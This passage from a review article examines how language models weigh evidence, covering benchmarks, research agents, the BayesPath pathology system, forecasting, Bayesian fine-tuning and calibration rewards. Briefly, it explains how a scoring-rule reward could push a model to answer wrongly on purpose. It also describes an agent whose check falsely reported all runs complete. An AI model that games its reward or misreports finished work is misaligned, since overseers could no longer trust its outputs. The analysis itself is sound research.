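A model can also be underconfident in level and overreact to every item. Suppose it thinks that H is true only 10% of the time, when the correct figure is 50%, and that it moves 5 decibans up or down on the 60%/40% clue, which deserves only 1.8:

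| | Model's credence | Share of cases in which H is true |
|---|---|---|
| Before looking for the clue | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Clue present | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Clue absent | 0.03 | 0.40 |

All three credences are too low, and the updates are nearly three times too large (β = 0.35). Telling the model the correct base rate would fix its starting point but would not correct the size of its updates.

The frontier models' updates also partly cancelled out. Over 16 results, Opus 5 moved an average of 1.4 decibans towards the truth, the least of all the models, while untrained Qwen3 without reasoning moved 4.4. On gene knockouts, neither frontier model's average probability for the correct verdict rose by more than chance could explain. But on average, every model raised its probability when a result supported the hypothesis and lowered it when a result counted against it. This finding covers only drugs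 and knockouts, because the catalogue of genetic variants has no results that count against a hypothesis.

### The same evidence in a different arrangement

Two further experiments tested coherence. In the first, Igoe and colleagues put one strong supporting result at the first, fourth, seventh or tenth place among nine neutral ones. The order carried no information, so it should have made no difference. In the second, they mirrored a supporting result by reversing the direction of its effect, then compared the update from the pair with the sum of the updates from each alone.

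| | Extra effect of coming first (decibans) | Gap between the pair and the sum (decibans) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3, no reasoning | +0.69 | 7.54 |
| Untrained Qwen3, with reasoning | +0.20 | 2.87 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | +0.18 | 0.94 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | −0.27 | 0.98 |
| Ibis0 classifier | +1.01 | 4.16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.03 | 0.26 |
| Opus 5 | −0.27 | 1.55 |

The classifier again combines the best forecasts with poor coherence. It has the largest order effect of all seven models, although 1 deciban is not much: it would move a credence of 0.50 to 0.56. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most coherent on both tests, without any training on the benchmark and despite its poor Brier score. (One sentence in the paper gives Opus 5's gap as 0.55, but the figure with a margin of error is 1.55.)

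The order effect clearly breaches the probability norm, but the gap in the second test may not. Weights of evidence add up only for independent items, and these pairs report opposite results for otherwise identical experiments. A careful biologist would suspect an error and trust both reports less. If the supporting report alone deserved 6 decibans and the opposing one −2, the sum would be 4, but a biologist who discarded both would not change their belief. The resulting gap of 4 decibans would be about as large as the classifier's.

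### Which results the models counted most

Bioinformaticians with doctorates ranked the types of result in each domain by how directly they bear on the hypothesis. For a drug hypothesis, they ranked results for the same drug in another cell line first, then results for a drug that works in the same way, and unrelated experiments last. Igoe and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between this order and the size of each model's updates.

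Ibis0 without reasoning agreed most closely with the experts, with correlations of 0.22 for drugs, 0.37 for knockouts and 0.18 for variants. The classifier's correlations were about half that, at 0.09, 0.19 and 0.09. For genetic variants, every model gave too much weight, judged by the experts' ranking, to findings about the same variant but a different trait. For drug effects, Opus 5 relied heavily on summaries of a drug's overall effect on a cell line, which the experts ranked below measurements of the gene itself.

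An ideal reasoner would not have a correlation of 1 either, because relevance describes the type of experiment, while the weight of evidence also depends on the result. In the drug domain, 88% of the results are inconclusive, and an inconclusive result from the most relevant type of experiment may deserve a smaller update than a striking result from a less relevant type. Igoe and colleagues leave open whether the models or the experts are wrong when they disagree. Counting how often a hypothesis turns out true after each type of supporting result could help settle this.

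### Choosing the next experiment

Igoe and colleagues then hid the results of 16 possible experiments and let the models choose which to reveal. They measured the information gained as the fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is one bit at a credence of 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. The simpler way to choose an experiment was to ask a model which would be most informative. In the other method, a second trained model generated a supportive and an unsupportive result for each candidate experiment, and the Ibis0 classifier gave its credence after each result. The program then chose the experiment with the largest expected fall in entropy.

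When the first experiment was chosen by calculation, it yielded 0.155 bits on average, compared with at most 0.062 when any model was asked directly and 0.023 when the choice was random. From a credence of 0.5, a gain of 0.155 bits means moving to about 0.73 (or 0.27), and a gain of 0.062 bits means moving to about 0.65 (or 0.35). The claim in the paper's abstract that Ibis0 is 2.5 times more efficient than the best frontier model rests on the ratio of 0.155 to 0.062. But when asked directly, Ibis0 without reasoning did no better than the other models, so calibration alone did not improve its choices.

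The measure also favours the winning method. The method's calculation selects experiments expected to move the classifier's credences, and the measure uses those same credences to determine how much information each choice yielded. Since the classifier overreacts, some of that apparent information may be unwarranted movement. Measured by credence in the correct verdict, which is closer to the goal, the method needed 30 to 40% fewer experiments than random choice but was only slightly better than asking Opus 5. The study did not test a frontier model with the same calculation, so we can't tell how much of the advantage comes from Ibis0's training.

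The benchmark as a whole has other limits. Igoe and colleagues trained one family of models at one size, and they designed the test on which their company's models do best. They have released the data, the models and every prediction, so others can check the results. The benchmark also presents evidence as tidy summaries with labels such as "same drug as target", whereas a scientist has to find the relevant results and notice how they bear on the question.

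### Research agents that leave evidence unused

AI research agents, programs in which a language model plans and runs experiments through software tools over many steps, face that harder task. According to Filbry and colleagues, such systems usually rate hypotheses with task-specific rules or experimental scores rather than tracking their probabilities. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied how agents handle evidence in eight areas, such as identifying an unknown molecule from its spectra. They ran agents more than 25,000 times with three models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B.

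Claude Sonnet 4.5 annotated a sample of the runs, marking each hypothesis, test, piece of evidence and change of mind in the agent's written reasoning, and the links between them. In 68% of these runs, the agent collected evidence and never used it. In 71%, it never revised a hypothesis, and contrary evidence led to a new one in only 26%. One agent retrieved a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the correct one, then guessed without consulting it. Another noticed that its proposed molecule did not match the measured spectrum, but submitted it anyway.

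The 68% is the share of records with at least one unused result, so records with more results are more likely to count. If an agent has a 10% chance of overlooking each result, the chance that a record contains an unused one is 41% with 5 results and 79% with 15. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used its tools most, which could explain why it had the worst rate, 81%, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS-120B, even though it performed best of the three models. Claude also revised hypotheses in response to contrary evidence more often than the others, in 41% of its records. The share of all results that went unused would be a fairer measure.

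The finding that agents ignore evidence is compatible with the finding that models overreact to it. In EDB-Bio, the prompt puts every result next to the hypothesis and asks for a probability, whereas an agent during a long task must decide for itself to stop and reconsider. The same model could overlook half of its results and overreact to the rest, and β would reflect only the overreaction because it excludes updates of zero. The studies also used different models. Ríos-García and colleagues recorded what the agents wrote but did not measure credences, so an agent's confidence may have changed without any trace in its text.

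*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) supports the idea that how an agent is asked matters. An agent that planned its own work moved from hypotheses to tests to evidence without ever stating a belief and revising it. It did both when the experimenters gave it a procedure that required it to state a belief in each hypothesis and revise it after seeing the evidence. Agents can therefore be made to report updates, but checking whether those updates are the right size would still require a test like β.

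More recent agents have similar lapses. *Into the Unknown* (2026) examined 64 attempts by nine agents at open research problems and found some in which the agent accepted results despite contradictory evidence. Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to check that all its planned experiments had finished, but based it on an incomplete schedule. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although the agent had never scheduled four others that its plan required. Even a perfect Bayesian that trusted the program would have been misled, so the agent's mistake was in how it produced the evidence, before any updating.

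## Exact Bayesian updating on unreliable readings of evidence

In some systems, a language model scores how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, and an ordinary program then applies Bayes' theorem to the scores. The program makes no arithmetic errors, and the order of the evidence doesn't affect its answer. If the resulting credences are still badly wrong, the error comes from the model's scores or from the program's assumptions about them.

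### How repeated readings compound an error

Suppose a model looks at five photographs of the same piece of tissue, and each time it reports a feature that favours cancer with a likelihood ratio of 3. Starting from even odds, a program that treats the readings as independent multiplies by 3 five times and reaches odds of 243 to 1, a credence of 0.996. But if all five photographs show the same feature and the model reads it the same way each time, the last four readings add nothing, and the correct odds are 3 to 1, a credence of 0.75. In such cases, a program that used only the first reading would have a Brier score of 0.19, while the program that used all five would have 0.25, about the same as always assigning a credence of 0.5.

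Readings of one source are often partly dependent. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives a standard formula by which k readings whose errors have correlation ρ carry as much information as k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. The formula is exact for normally distributed errors and only approximate for the example here.

| Correlation between errors | Five readings are worth | Odds of cancer | Credence |
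|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 243 to 1 | 0.996 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 21 to 1 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 6 to 1 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 to 1 | 0.75 |

Adding more readings helps less and less. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand readings are worth no more than two independent ones.

Language models that read the same document repeatedly make correlated errors. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) had a model extract information from invented documents and combined its reports as if they were independent. The range meant to contain the true value did so 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% of the time with 32 reports on the same document. The model's errors had a correlation of 0.72, so by the formula its 32 readings carried as much information as about 1.4 independent ones. Calibration recovered when Bara included this correlation in the calculation.

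Reading the reports doesn't show how dependent they are on one another. Three analysts who predict that a firm will default may have studied its accounts, its bank payments and its suppliers, or they may all have read the same credit-rating report. Bara proves that identical sets of reports can therefore justify different posteriors. A method that merged similar-looking reports did not solve the problem, because it responded strongly to changes in wording and hardly at all to changes in the number of underlying documents.

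### Tissue slides misread many times over

Wong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPath*, built a system of this kind to diagnose tissue slides, whose digital images are too large for a model to inspect in full detail. It uses three existing models without further training:

- An image model compares the slide at low magnification with the possible diagnoses, which gives the starting credences.
- A pathology model, the reader, describes one view of the slide at a time in words.
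- A text model scores how well each description fits each diagnosis.

The program updates its credences after each view and uses them to choose the next view. It stops when its credence in one diagnosis reaches 0.95 or after 26 views.

The hardest test for a simple version of this system had 221 slides and 30 types of cancer. When the program multiplied the uncorrected scores together, it was right 30.9% of the time, but its average confidence was 99.6%. That average was the same for right and wrong answers, so a doctor could not use the program's confidence to decide which diagnoses to trust. The ECE was 0.687, equal to the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

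The reader kept making the same mistakes. Lung adenocarcinoma scored highest for 44% of views, though only 5% of the slides showed that cancer. On 90% of slides, at least three views favoured the same wrong diagnosis.

Each multiplication applied Bayes' theorem correctly, given the program's assumptions that the scores were likelihoods and that the views were independent. Both assumptions were false, so the program erred in the same way as the forecaster who mistook 60% and 40% for 90% and 10%. Even with partly corrected scores, the program's ECE on this test grew as it read more views.

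### How BayesPath corrects for its reader

The first correction removes the models' general preference for certain answers. The program divides each diagnosis's score by the average score that diagnosis received on other slides. Suppose a view scores 0.50 for lung cancer and 0.10 for ovarian cancer, and the averages on other slides are 0.40 and 0.05. The raw scores favour lung cancer by 5 to 1. The corrected scores are 1.25 and 2, which favour ovarian cancer by 1.6 to 1.

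This correction works without labels for the other slides. But the averages also reflect how common each cancer is, so dividing by them may remove real base rates along with the bias. That matters little in a test with many cancers of roughly similar frequency. A hospital that sees one cancer far more often than the others would have to put the base rate back in.

The second correction limits what repeated views can add. The program averages the corrected scores over the whole budget of views instead of multiplying them, and counts each unread view as 1, which is neutral. In the example with five photographs, suppose there are only two possible diagnoses and each view gives them corrected scores of 1.5 and 0.5:

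| Views read (of five) | Odds if multiplied | Odds if averaged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |
| 4 | 81 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |
| 5 | 243 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

Wong and colleagues show that averaging is exact Bayesian updating if only one unknown view carries evidence about the diagnosis and the others would look the same whatever the disease. This assumption is a poor fit for real tissue, where a tumour may fill many views. But averaging ensures that no number of similar views can support a diagnosis more than the best single view does.

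The third correction accounts for how often specific cancers are mistaken for each other. The program reduces each view to a vote for the diagnosis it supports most, then estimates how often views of each cancer produce each vote. Views of ovarian cancer produced a vote for lung cancer 41% of the time, compared with 14% for uterine cancer, so a lung vote is 4.7 decibans of evidence for ovarian over uterine cancer. A lung vote also slightly favors prostate cancer over lung cancer, because views of prostate cancer produced lung votes 60% of the time and views of lung cancer 54%.

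To estimate these rates without knowing any diagnosis, the program starts with the image model's guess for each slide. It counts the votes that go with each guessed diagnosis, uses the resulting table to improve the guesses, recounts, and repeats this 50 times. The method assumes that the image model and the reader make independent errors. If both mistook ovarian for lung cancer on the same slides, the table would record the mistake as a correct reading. The estimated confusions correlated at 0.78 with the true ones on slides not used in the estimate.

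Votes from one slide are still dependent, so the program gives each vote 1/26 of its full weight. A lung vote then adds only 0.18 decibans in favor of ovarian over uterine cancer, and 26 lung votes add 4.7.

All three corrections keep Bayes' theorem but change the evidence from "this view shows lung cancer" to "the reader labels this view as showing lung cancer". Philosophers disagree about whether a reasoner should correct its own judgements in this way, but here the reader is separate from the program, so the program can treat the reader's output like the result of a medical test with known error rates.

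### What improved

| Method, on 30 types of cancer | Accuracy | ECE | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected scores multiplied | 30.9% | 0.687 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Bias removed, then multiplied | 41.6% | 0.527 | 98.0% | 91.7% |
| BayesPath | 69.8% | 0.103 | 68.5% | 41.9% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from averaging the views, which limits the effect of repeated evidence. With every type of cancer weighted equally, accuracy was 20.9% without corrections, 36.0% after removing the bias, 73.0% after averaging the views, and 75.3% with the table of confusions. The table helped most on the 17% of slides where the right diagnosis was not the top choice in any view. It raised accuracy on those slides from 23% to 39%, which no method could do by treating the readings as correct.

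The limit on repetition seems to make BayesPath underconfident on this test, although Wong and colleagues write that it does not. By their figures, its average confidence over all answers is about 60%, nine points below its accuracy, and this gap accounts for most of the remaining ECE. Counting 26 views as one is probably too strict, since some of them show different tissue.

Better calibration did not always mean accurate diagnoses. On a test of grading prostate cancer, the ECE fell from 0.671 to 0.127, but BayesPath chose the correct grade out of six only 28% of the time. Correcting for the reader's errors brought BayesPath's confidence closer to its accuracy, but could not make up for much of the information missing from the readings.

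### Asking a language model to keep the belief

Wong and colleagues also gave the image model's starting probabilities and the reader's descriptions to a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, and asked it for the diagnosis. In a second version, they told the model to keep a probability for each diagnosis and update it after every view. In a third, they also warned it that all the reports came from one imperfect model, which repeats its mistakes and overuses some diagnoses. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with every class counting equally in the first three columns.

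| | Cancer type | Organ | Prostate grade | Pathologists' questions | Other slide questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, plain prompt | 36.8 | 68.0 | 22.1 | 48.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen, told to keep a belief | 44.6 | 66.8 | 20.3 | 48.4 | 54.8 |
| Qwen, also warned of repeated mistakes | 47.7 | 68.7 | 21.7 | 47.7 | 55.3 |
| BayesPath | 75.3 | 83.4 | 28.2 | 47.7 | 58.4 |

Prompting Qwen to keep a belief and giving it the warning helped with cancer types but made little difference elsewhere. A smaller Qwen model did slightly worse on average with either prompt. The comparison with BayesPath is not entirely fair, because BayesPath had learned from other slides which diagnoses were overused, while Qwen saw one slide at a time and its warning did not name them. Giving Qwen the table of confusions would show whether it lacked the information or the ability to use it. The comparison also covers only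 accuracy, not how well calibrated Qwen's probabilities were.

Multiplying likelihood ratios can be worse than a language model's informal judgement. Ideally, repeating a description of a cancer slide would not change the diagnosis. When the experimenters copied one description 16 times, the bias-corrected program that multiplied its scores changed 59% of its diagnoses, the smaller Qwen model changed 16%, and BayesPath changed 9%.

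### When counting a source once is too strict

A common remedy for double counting is to tell a model to count each source only once. Shao and colleagues tested this in a game with a known correct posterior. Two sources each give a view on whether a hidden state is 0 or 1, and the model receives three reports of each view, any of which may garble it. Every report is right 65% of the time, and the prompt gives all the error rates. They varied only how strongly a source's reports depend on one another.

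The last column gives the weight that Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model answering without extended reasoning, put on three agreeing reports. The credence is for someone who starts at 0.5 and hears from only one source.

| Correlation between a source's reports | Three agreeing reports are worth | Correct credence | Weight given by Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.86 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.74 | 2.6 |
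| 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.69 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.65 | 2.9 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the source is right about 75% of the time, and each report misstates the source's view about 20% of the time. Three matching reports make it nearly certain what the source's view was, but that view may still be wrong, so the three together are stronger evidence than one report and much weaker evidence than three independent reports.

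Haiku gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level of dependence. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which did reason, weighted them almost exactly correctly without any special instruction. Telling these two models to count each source once therefore made their answers worse when the reports were independent. They followed the instruction in all 744 of those cases, and it typically moved their answers about 0.2 away from the correct posterior. The instruction also worsened Haiku's answers when the reports were independent, but improved them when the reports were fully dependent. A correction helps only if it addresses a mistake the model makes, and a strong model that knows the error rates may not need one.

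### Scoring search results for a forecast

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, describes a forecasting system that has to weigh evidence whose error rates nobody knows. A language model searches the web over several steps to predict whether an event will happen. After each step, it writes down the evidence for and against, the open questions and a revised probability. Murphy compared these verbal revisions with explicit Bayesian updating on the same search results.

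For the explicit version, a model from Google's Gemini Flash series read each set of results twice, in separate requests. It first assumed that the answer to the question was yes and rated how typical the results would be in that case, from 0 to 10. It then did the same for no. The program added 0.5 to each rating, so that a zero could not rule out an answer, and divided the first by the second to get the likelihood ratio. For example, ratings of 8 and 3 give 8.5/3.5, or about 2.4 (3.9 decibans). Asking the model directly for the logarithm of the likelihood ratio worked worse, because the answers were inflated and often had the wrong sign.

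To allow for dependent evidence, the program multiplied the total weight of evidence by α, which is the same as raising every likelihood ratio to the power α. If five searches each have a ratio of 3, an α of 1 gives odds of 243 to 1, and an α of 0.35 gives about 7 to 1. Murphy tried several values and reported the best one for each version. The Brier Index is 100 × (1 − the square root of the Brier score), so higher is better, and a forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 50.

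| Method | Best α | Brier Index | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting forecast, no searches | – | 63.08 | 0.117 |
| Ratings of the raw results alone | 0.05 | 63.11 | 0.114 |
| Ratings that also took account of all earlier results | 0 | 63.08 | 0.117 |
| Ratings of summaries, given earlier summaries and notes | 0.35 | 65.73 | 0.103 |
| Model revises its probability in words | – | 70.38 | 0.083 |

In the third row, ignoring the ratings worked better than using them. Even the most accurate explicit version had a Brier score of about 0.117, compared with 0.088 for revision in words. The test used only 80 questions, so small differences between the explicit versions mean little. The explicit versions did worse than revision in words even though choosing α on the same questions gave them an advantage. But the full system runs mostly on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger model than the one that supplied the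 ratings, which may explain part of the gap.

Revising in words also lets a model reconsider old evidence. One question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the model kept its probability at 0.65 through several inconclusive searches, then submitted 0.28 without finding anything new. It had combined two earlier clues that the site used fixed map images, which are slow to change. The site did not display the name before the deadline. The explicit program could not have made this correction, because it weighs each set of results only once, when it arrives.

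Explicit updating did better than the language model on slides but worse on forecasts. One likely reason is that BayesPath could learn more about its reader's mistakes than Murphy could. A single α shrinks all the evidence by the same proportion, so a rating that points the wrong way still does so at any α above zero. BayesPath could correct a misleading reading because it had many slides with the same 30 possible diagnoses and could estimate what each vote meant. Murphy's questions were about different events, so it had no such record to learn from. BayesPath also lacked such a record on its last two tests, where each question came with its own set of answers. It could not estimate the bias or the confusions there, and it scored 47.7% and 58.4%, against 48.7% and 55.8% for Qwen with a plain prompt.

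## Training on correct answers and training on Bayesian answers

BayesPath left its models unchanged and corrected their readings from outside. Researchers can also train a model to weigh evidence better, but they must decide what to reward. They could reward correct answers, confidence that matches accuracy, the answers a Bayesian would give, or probabilities that are consistent with one another. A model can improve a great deal on one of these without improving on the others.

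### Learning which flight a user wants

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had models act as flight-booking assistants for simulated users. In each of five rounds, the model saw three flights that differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and recommended one. It then learned which flight the user wanted. The users never described their preferences, so the model had to infer them from these choices.

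Each simulated user gives each of four features a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 and picks the flight with the highest weighted total. Excluding the user who gives all four a weight of 0, there are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users, few enough for exact Bayesian updating. A program called the Bayesian Assistant starts by treating all 624 as equally likely. After each choice, it rules out every user who would have chosen differently, then recommends the flight that scores best on the average weights of those who remain.

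Qiu and colleagues measured accuracy on 100 new sets of three flights after each round. The Bayesian Assistant was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. The language models, which are now old, improved much less. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45% to 51% and GPT-4.1 Mini from 40% to 42%. People who took the assistant's role went from 39% to 47%.

The researchers then trained three small models on 6,240 sample conversations. In one version, which they call oracle teaching, the assistant in the samples always recommends the flight the user wants. In the other, Bayesian teaching, it recommends what the Bayesian Assistant would, which is often wrong in early rounds. Each cell below gives a model's final-round accuracy in percent before this training, after oracle teaching, and after Bayesian teaching.

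| | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 / 61 / 76 | 37 / 53 / 66 | 54 / 61 / 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38 / 62 / 75 | 41 / 56 / 65 | 59 / 63 / 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 / 53 / 68 | 36 / 48 / 59 | 43 / 66 / 69 |

Bayesian teaching outperformed oracle teaching in all nine comparisons, although the training included only flights. The hotel task closely resembles the flight task. The shopping task uses descriptions of real products, and nobody knows the correct posterior for it, so the gains show better recommendations but not necessarily Bayesian ones. The advantage was also smaller for shopping, at 3 to 12 points versus 13 to 15 for flights.

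The models that had learned from the Bayesian Assistant did better than the Assistant itself with human users, whose choices sometimes contradicted their stated preferences. This is probably because the Assistant gives zero probability to any type of user who would have chosen differently, so one careless choice can permanently rule out the right type.

### Why a wrong guess can teach more than the right answer

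In an early round, the user's choice depends partly on preferences that the conversation hasn't revealed yet. Suppose 60% of the users who fit the choices so far would want flight 1, 25% flight 2 and 15% flight 3, and the Bayesian Assistant recommends flight 1. Under oracle teaching, the answer that follows this kind of evidence is flight 1 in 60% of examples and another flight in the rest. In a sample of three such examples, flight 1 would be the majority answer only 65% of the time. Under Bayesian teaching, flight 1 is the answer every time, so each example shows what the evidence supports.

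With enough examples, the noise in the correct answers should average out. Both kinds of training used log loss, so oracle teaching would ideally produce a model that gives the three flights probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, which would satisfy both norms. The trained models fell well short of that. Noise may not be the only reason, because Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they used more examples.

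A model that learned perfectly from Bayesian teaching would make good decisions but have overconfident token probabilities. The training samples contain the Bayesian Assistant's best guess but not the probability it assigned to that guess, so the model would give flight 1 a probability of 1, although the user wants it only 60% of the time. The study's main measures, accuracy and agreement with the Bayesian Assistant, can't reveal this overconfidence.

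*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined the same models more closely, mainly the Gemma versions. Gemma made the same recommendation as the Bayesian Assistant 84% of the time after Bayesian teaching and 69% after oracle teaching. Its uncertainty also correlated more strongly with the Bayesian Assistant's after Bayesian teaching (0.61) than after oracle teaching (0.30). For this comparison, the paper used a softened version of the Bayesian Assistant that spreads its choice over flights with similar scores.

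That correlation is weaker evidence of good credences than it seems. When two flights score almost the same, the program's recommendation is hard to predict, so a model imitating the program will divide its probability between them. That split reflects doubt about the recommendation, which need not match the chance that the user wants a different flight. The models also put more probability on their favourite flight than the softened program did.

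Probes of the models' internal activity found estimates of the user's preferences after both kinds of training, and the estimates were closer to the program's after Bayesian teaching. When Tsvilodub and colleagues transferred the Bayesian-taught model's estimates into the oracle-taught model, the oracle-taught model agreed with the program more often than before, but still less often than the Bayesian-taught model. The oracle-taught model's own estimates also contained more information than its recommendations reflected. Bayesian teaching seems to have improved both the model's beliefs and how it uses them to choose.

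Training did not always improve a model's stated beliefs. Qiu and colleagues asked the models to rate the user's preferences on a scale from 1 to 5, then calculated a recommendation from the ratings. Training made Qwen's direct recommendations far more accurate but did not improve the recommendations calculated from its ratings, so an experimenter who measured only the ratings would have missed the improvement.

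### A reward for honest confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and the model's stated confidence has no effect on the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier term:

reward = C − (q − C)²

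Here C is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. A correct answer with confidence 0.9 scores 0.99, while a wrong answer scores −0.81 with confidence 0.9 and −0.01 with confidence 0.1.

If an answer has a probability p of being correct and the model states a confidence of q, the expected reward simplifies to p² − (q − p)². For any given answer, this is highest when q equals p, which rewards honest confidence. The expected reward is then p², so the model gets the most by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. With honest confidence, an answer with a probability of 0.7 receives 0.49 on average, and one with a probability of 0.3 receives 0.09.

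Without the reward for correctness, a model that states its true probability of being correct, p, as its confidence would have an expected score of −p(1 − p). An answer with a probability of 0.7 would score −0.21 on average, while a certainly wrong answer given with a confidence of 0 would score 0. The model would therefore do best by giving wrong answers on purpose. The logarithmic score has this problem even with the correctness term, because its penalties are unlimited. An answer with a probability of 0.6 would score −0.07 on average, which is still less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer. *Rewarding Doubt* describes a similar method with a reward based on the logarithmic score, and Damani and colleagues warn that training on a scoring rule alone can reduce accuracy in this way.

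They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. One of the paragraphs was missing in a third of the questions, and both were missing in another third. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other question sets, including trivia, science and mathematics.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Discrimination | Accuracy, other collections | ECE, other collections | Discrimination, other collections |
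|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus a separate classifier for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward with the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model rewarded only for correctness had an ECE equal to its share of wrong answers, and its confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, as one would expect if it claimed to be nearly certain every time. Adding the Brier term almost eliminated the calibration error on the training task and lowered accuracy by about one point. In a second experiment, on mathematics, it also reduced the ECE, from 0.26 to 0.10, while accuracy stayed at about 73%. The improvement carried over only partly to other datasets, where the calibration error still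 averaged 21 points.

The reward affected calibration much more than the instructions did. Prompting the model rewarded only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model whose reward included a Brier term reached 0.09 even when it was made to skip that analysis. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that common kinds of reinforcement learning make models overconfident, whereas supervised training on example answers calibrates them.

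Damani and colleagues also tested one kind of coherence by adding up the model's confidence in rival answers to the same question, as Matta and colleagues did. On the training task, the sums clustered around 1. On other collections they exceeded 1, but by less than after training without the Brier term.

Training scores each answer separately, but the reward can still discourage such contradictions. If a model gives Paris 0.6 on one attempt and Lyon 0.7 on another, its average confidence is 0.65, but its average accuracy can't exceed 0.5 because at most one of the answers is correct. A model that frequently does this loses reward. The pressure is weaker for answers that the model rarely gives, because training rarely scores them.

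None of these measures tracks how the probability of a single hypothesis changes as evidence arrives. The training questions could be used to test this by asking for the probability of the same answer with and without the missing paragraph. A good Brier score would not establish that a model updates correctly, as the Ibis0 classifier's oversized updates showed.

### A penalty for bets that lose whatever happens

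Matta and colleagues propose training for coherence directly, using what they call reinforcement learning from exploitation. It treats a model's credences as prices at which the model would buy or sell bets, and penalises the model if someone could combine those bets into a Dutch book.

For example, Gemma gave contradictory forecasts about Donbass, which Filbry and colleagues collected. It put the probability of Russian control at 0.70 for at least 70% of the region and 0.80 for at least 75%. If two contracts each pay $100 when the respective event happens, a bettor can buy the first from Gemma for $70 and sell Gemma the second for $80, which leaves Gemma $10 down before the outcome is known.

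| Share under Russian control | Gemma pays on the first contract | Gemma receives on the second | Gemma's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70% | $0 | $0 | −$10 |
| From 70% to just under 75% | $100 | $0 | −$110 |
| 75% or more | $100 | $100 | −$10 |

Gemma loses at least $10, and the bettor needs no opinion about the war. If both probabilities were 0.75, the sure loss would disappear.

The size of the sure loss also measures how incoherent the probabilities are. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) restates the known result that the largest sure loss for a fixed total stake equals the distance to the nearest coherent set of probabilities. If the bettor trades half of each contract, Gemma's sure loss is $5 on a total stake of $100. That ratio, 0.05, is how far each probability has to move to reach 0.75.

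Such a penalty requires no correct answers, so it also works for events that haven't happened yet. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) use the largest guaranteed profit to measure the incoherence of forecasts about stock returns. They find that irrelevant details in the prompt can increase this profit by a factor of ten.

In the abstract of *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, Matta and colleagues report that their method, applied to four patterns of related questions, improved coherence more than fine-tuning with the Brier score did, both on the kind of data used in training and on other data. The evidence for the method is thin. The comparison favours it, since coherence is what it trains for, and the abstract includes no figures and no calibration result for the trained model. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation*, the other version of the work, leaves the method out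 and describes fine-tuning against two of these kinds of violation as unexplored.

A calibration result would be especially important here because the penalty doesn't depend on what is true. Gemma could avoid the loss with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.75, 0.99 and 0.99, or 0.02 and 0.01. Matta and colleagues' audit shows how easily extreme answers pass this kind of test. Its rate of lower confidence on easier questions was 31% when confidence was measured by sampling, but only 4.9% with stated confidence, because nearly all the stated confidences were close to 1. Requiring the probabilities of rival answers to sum to 1 would prevent Gemma from making them all close to 1 or all close to 0. It would not catch the overconfident forecaster, whose probabilities of 0.9 for H and 0.1 for its negation are coherent.

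Bets can also expose incoherent updating, as *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) explains. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.5 and expects one of two equally likely test results, after which its probability will be 0.7 or 0.5. It breaks the martingale property, because its expected later probability is 0.6. A bettor can exploit this in three steps:

- The bettor buys from the model, for $50, a contract that pays $100 if the claim is true.
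- The bettor sells the model, for $60, a contract that pays $70 after one result and $50 after the other. By the model's own probabilities, this is a fair price.
- After the result, the model collects the $70 or $50 and spends all of it on a new $100 contract on the claim, again at its own price.

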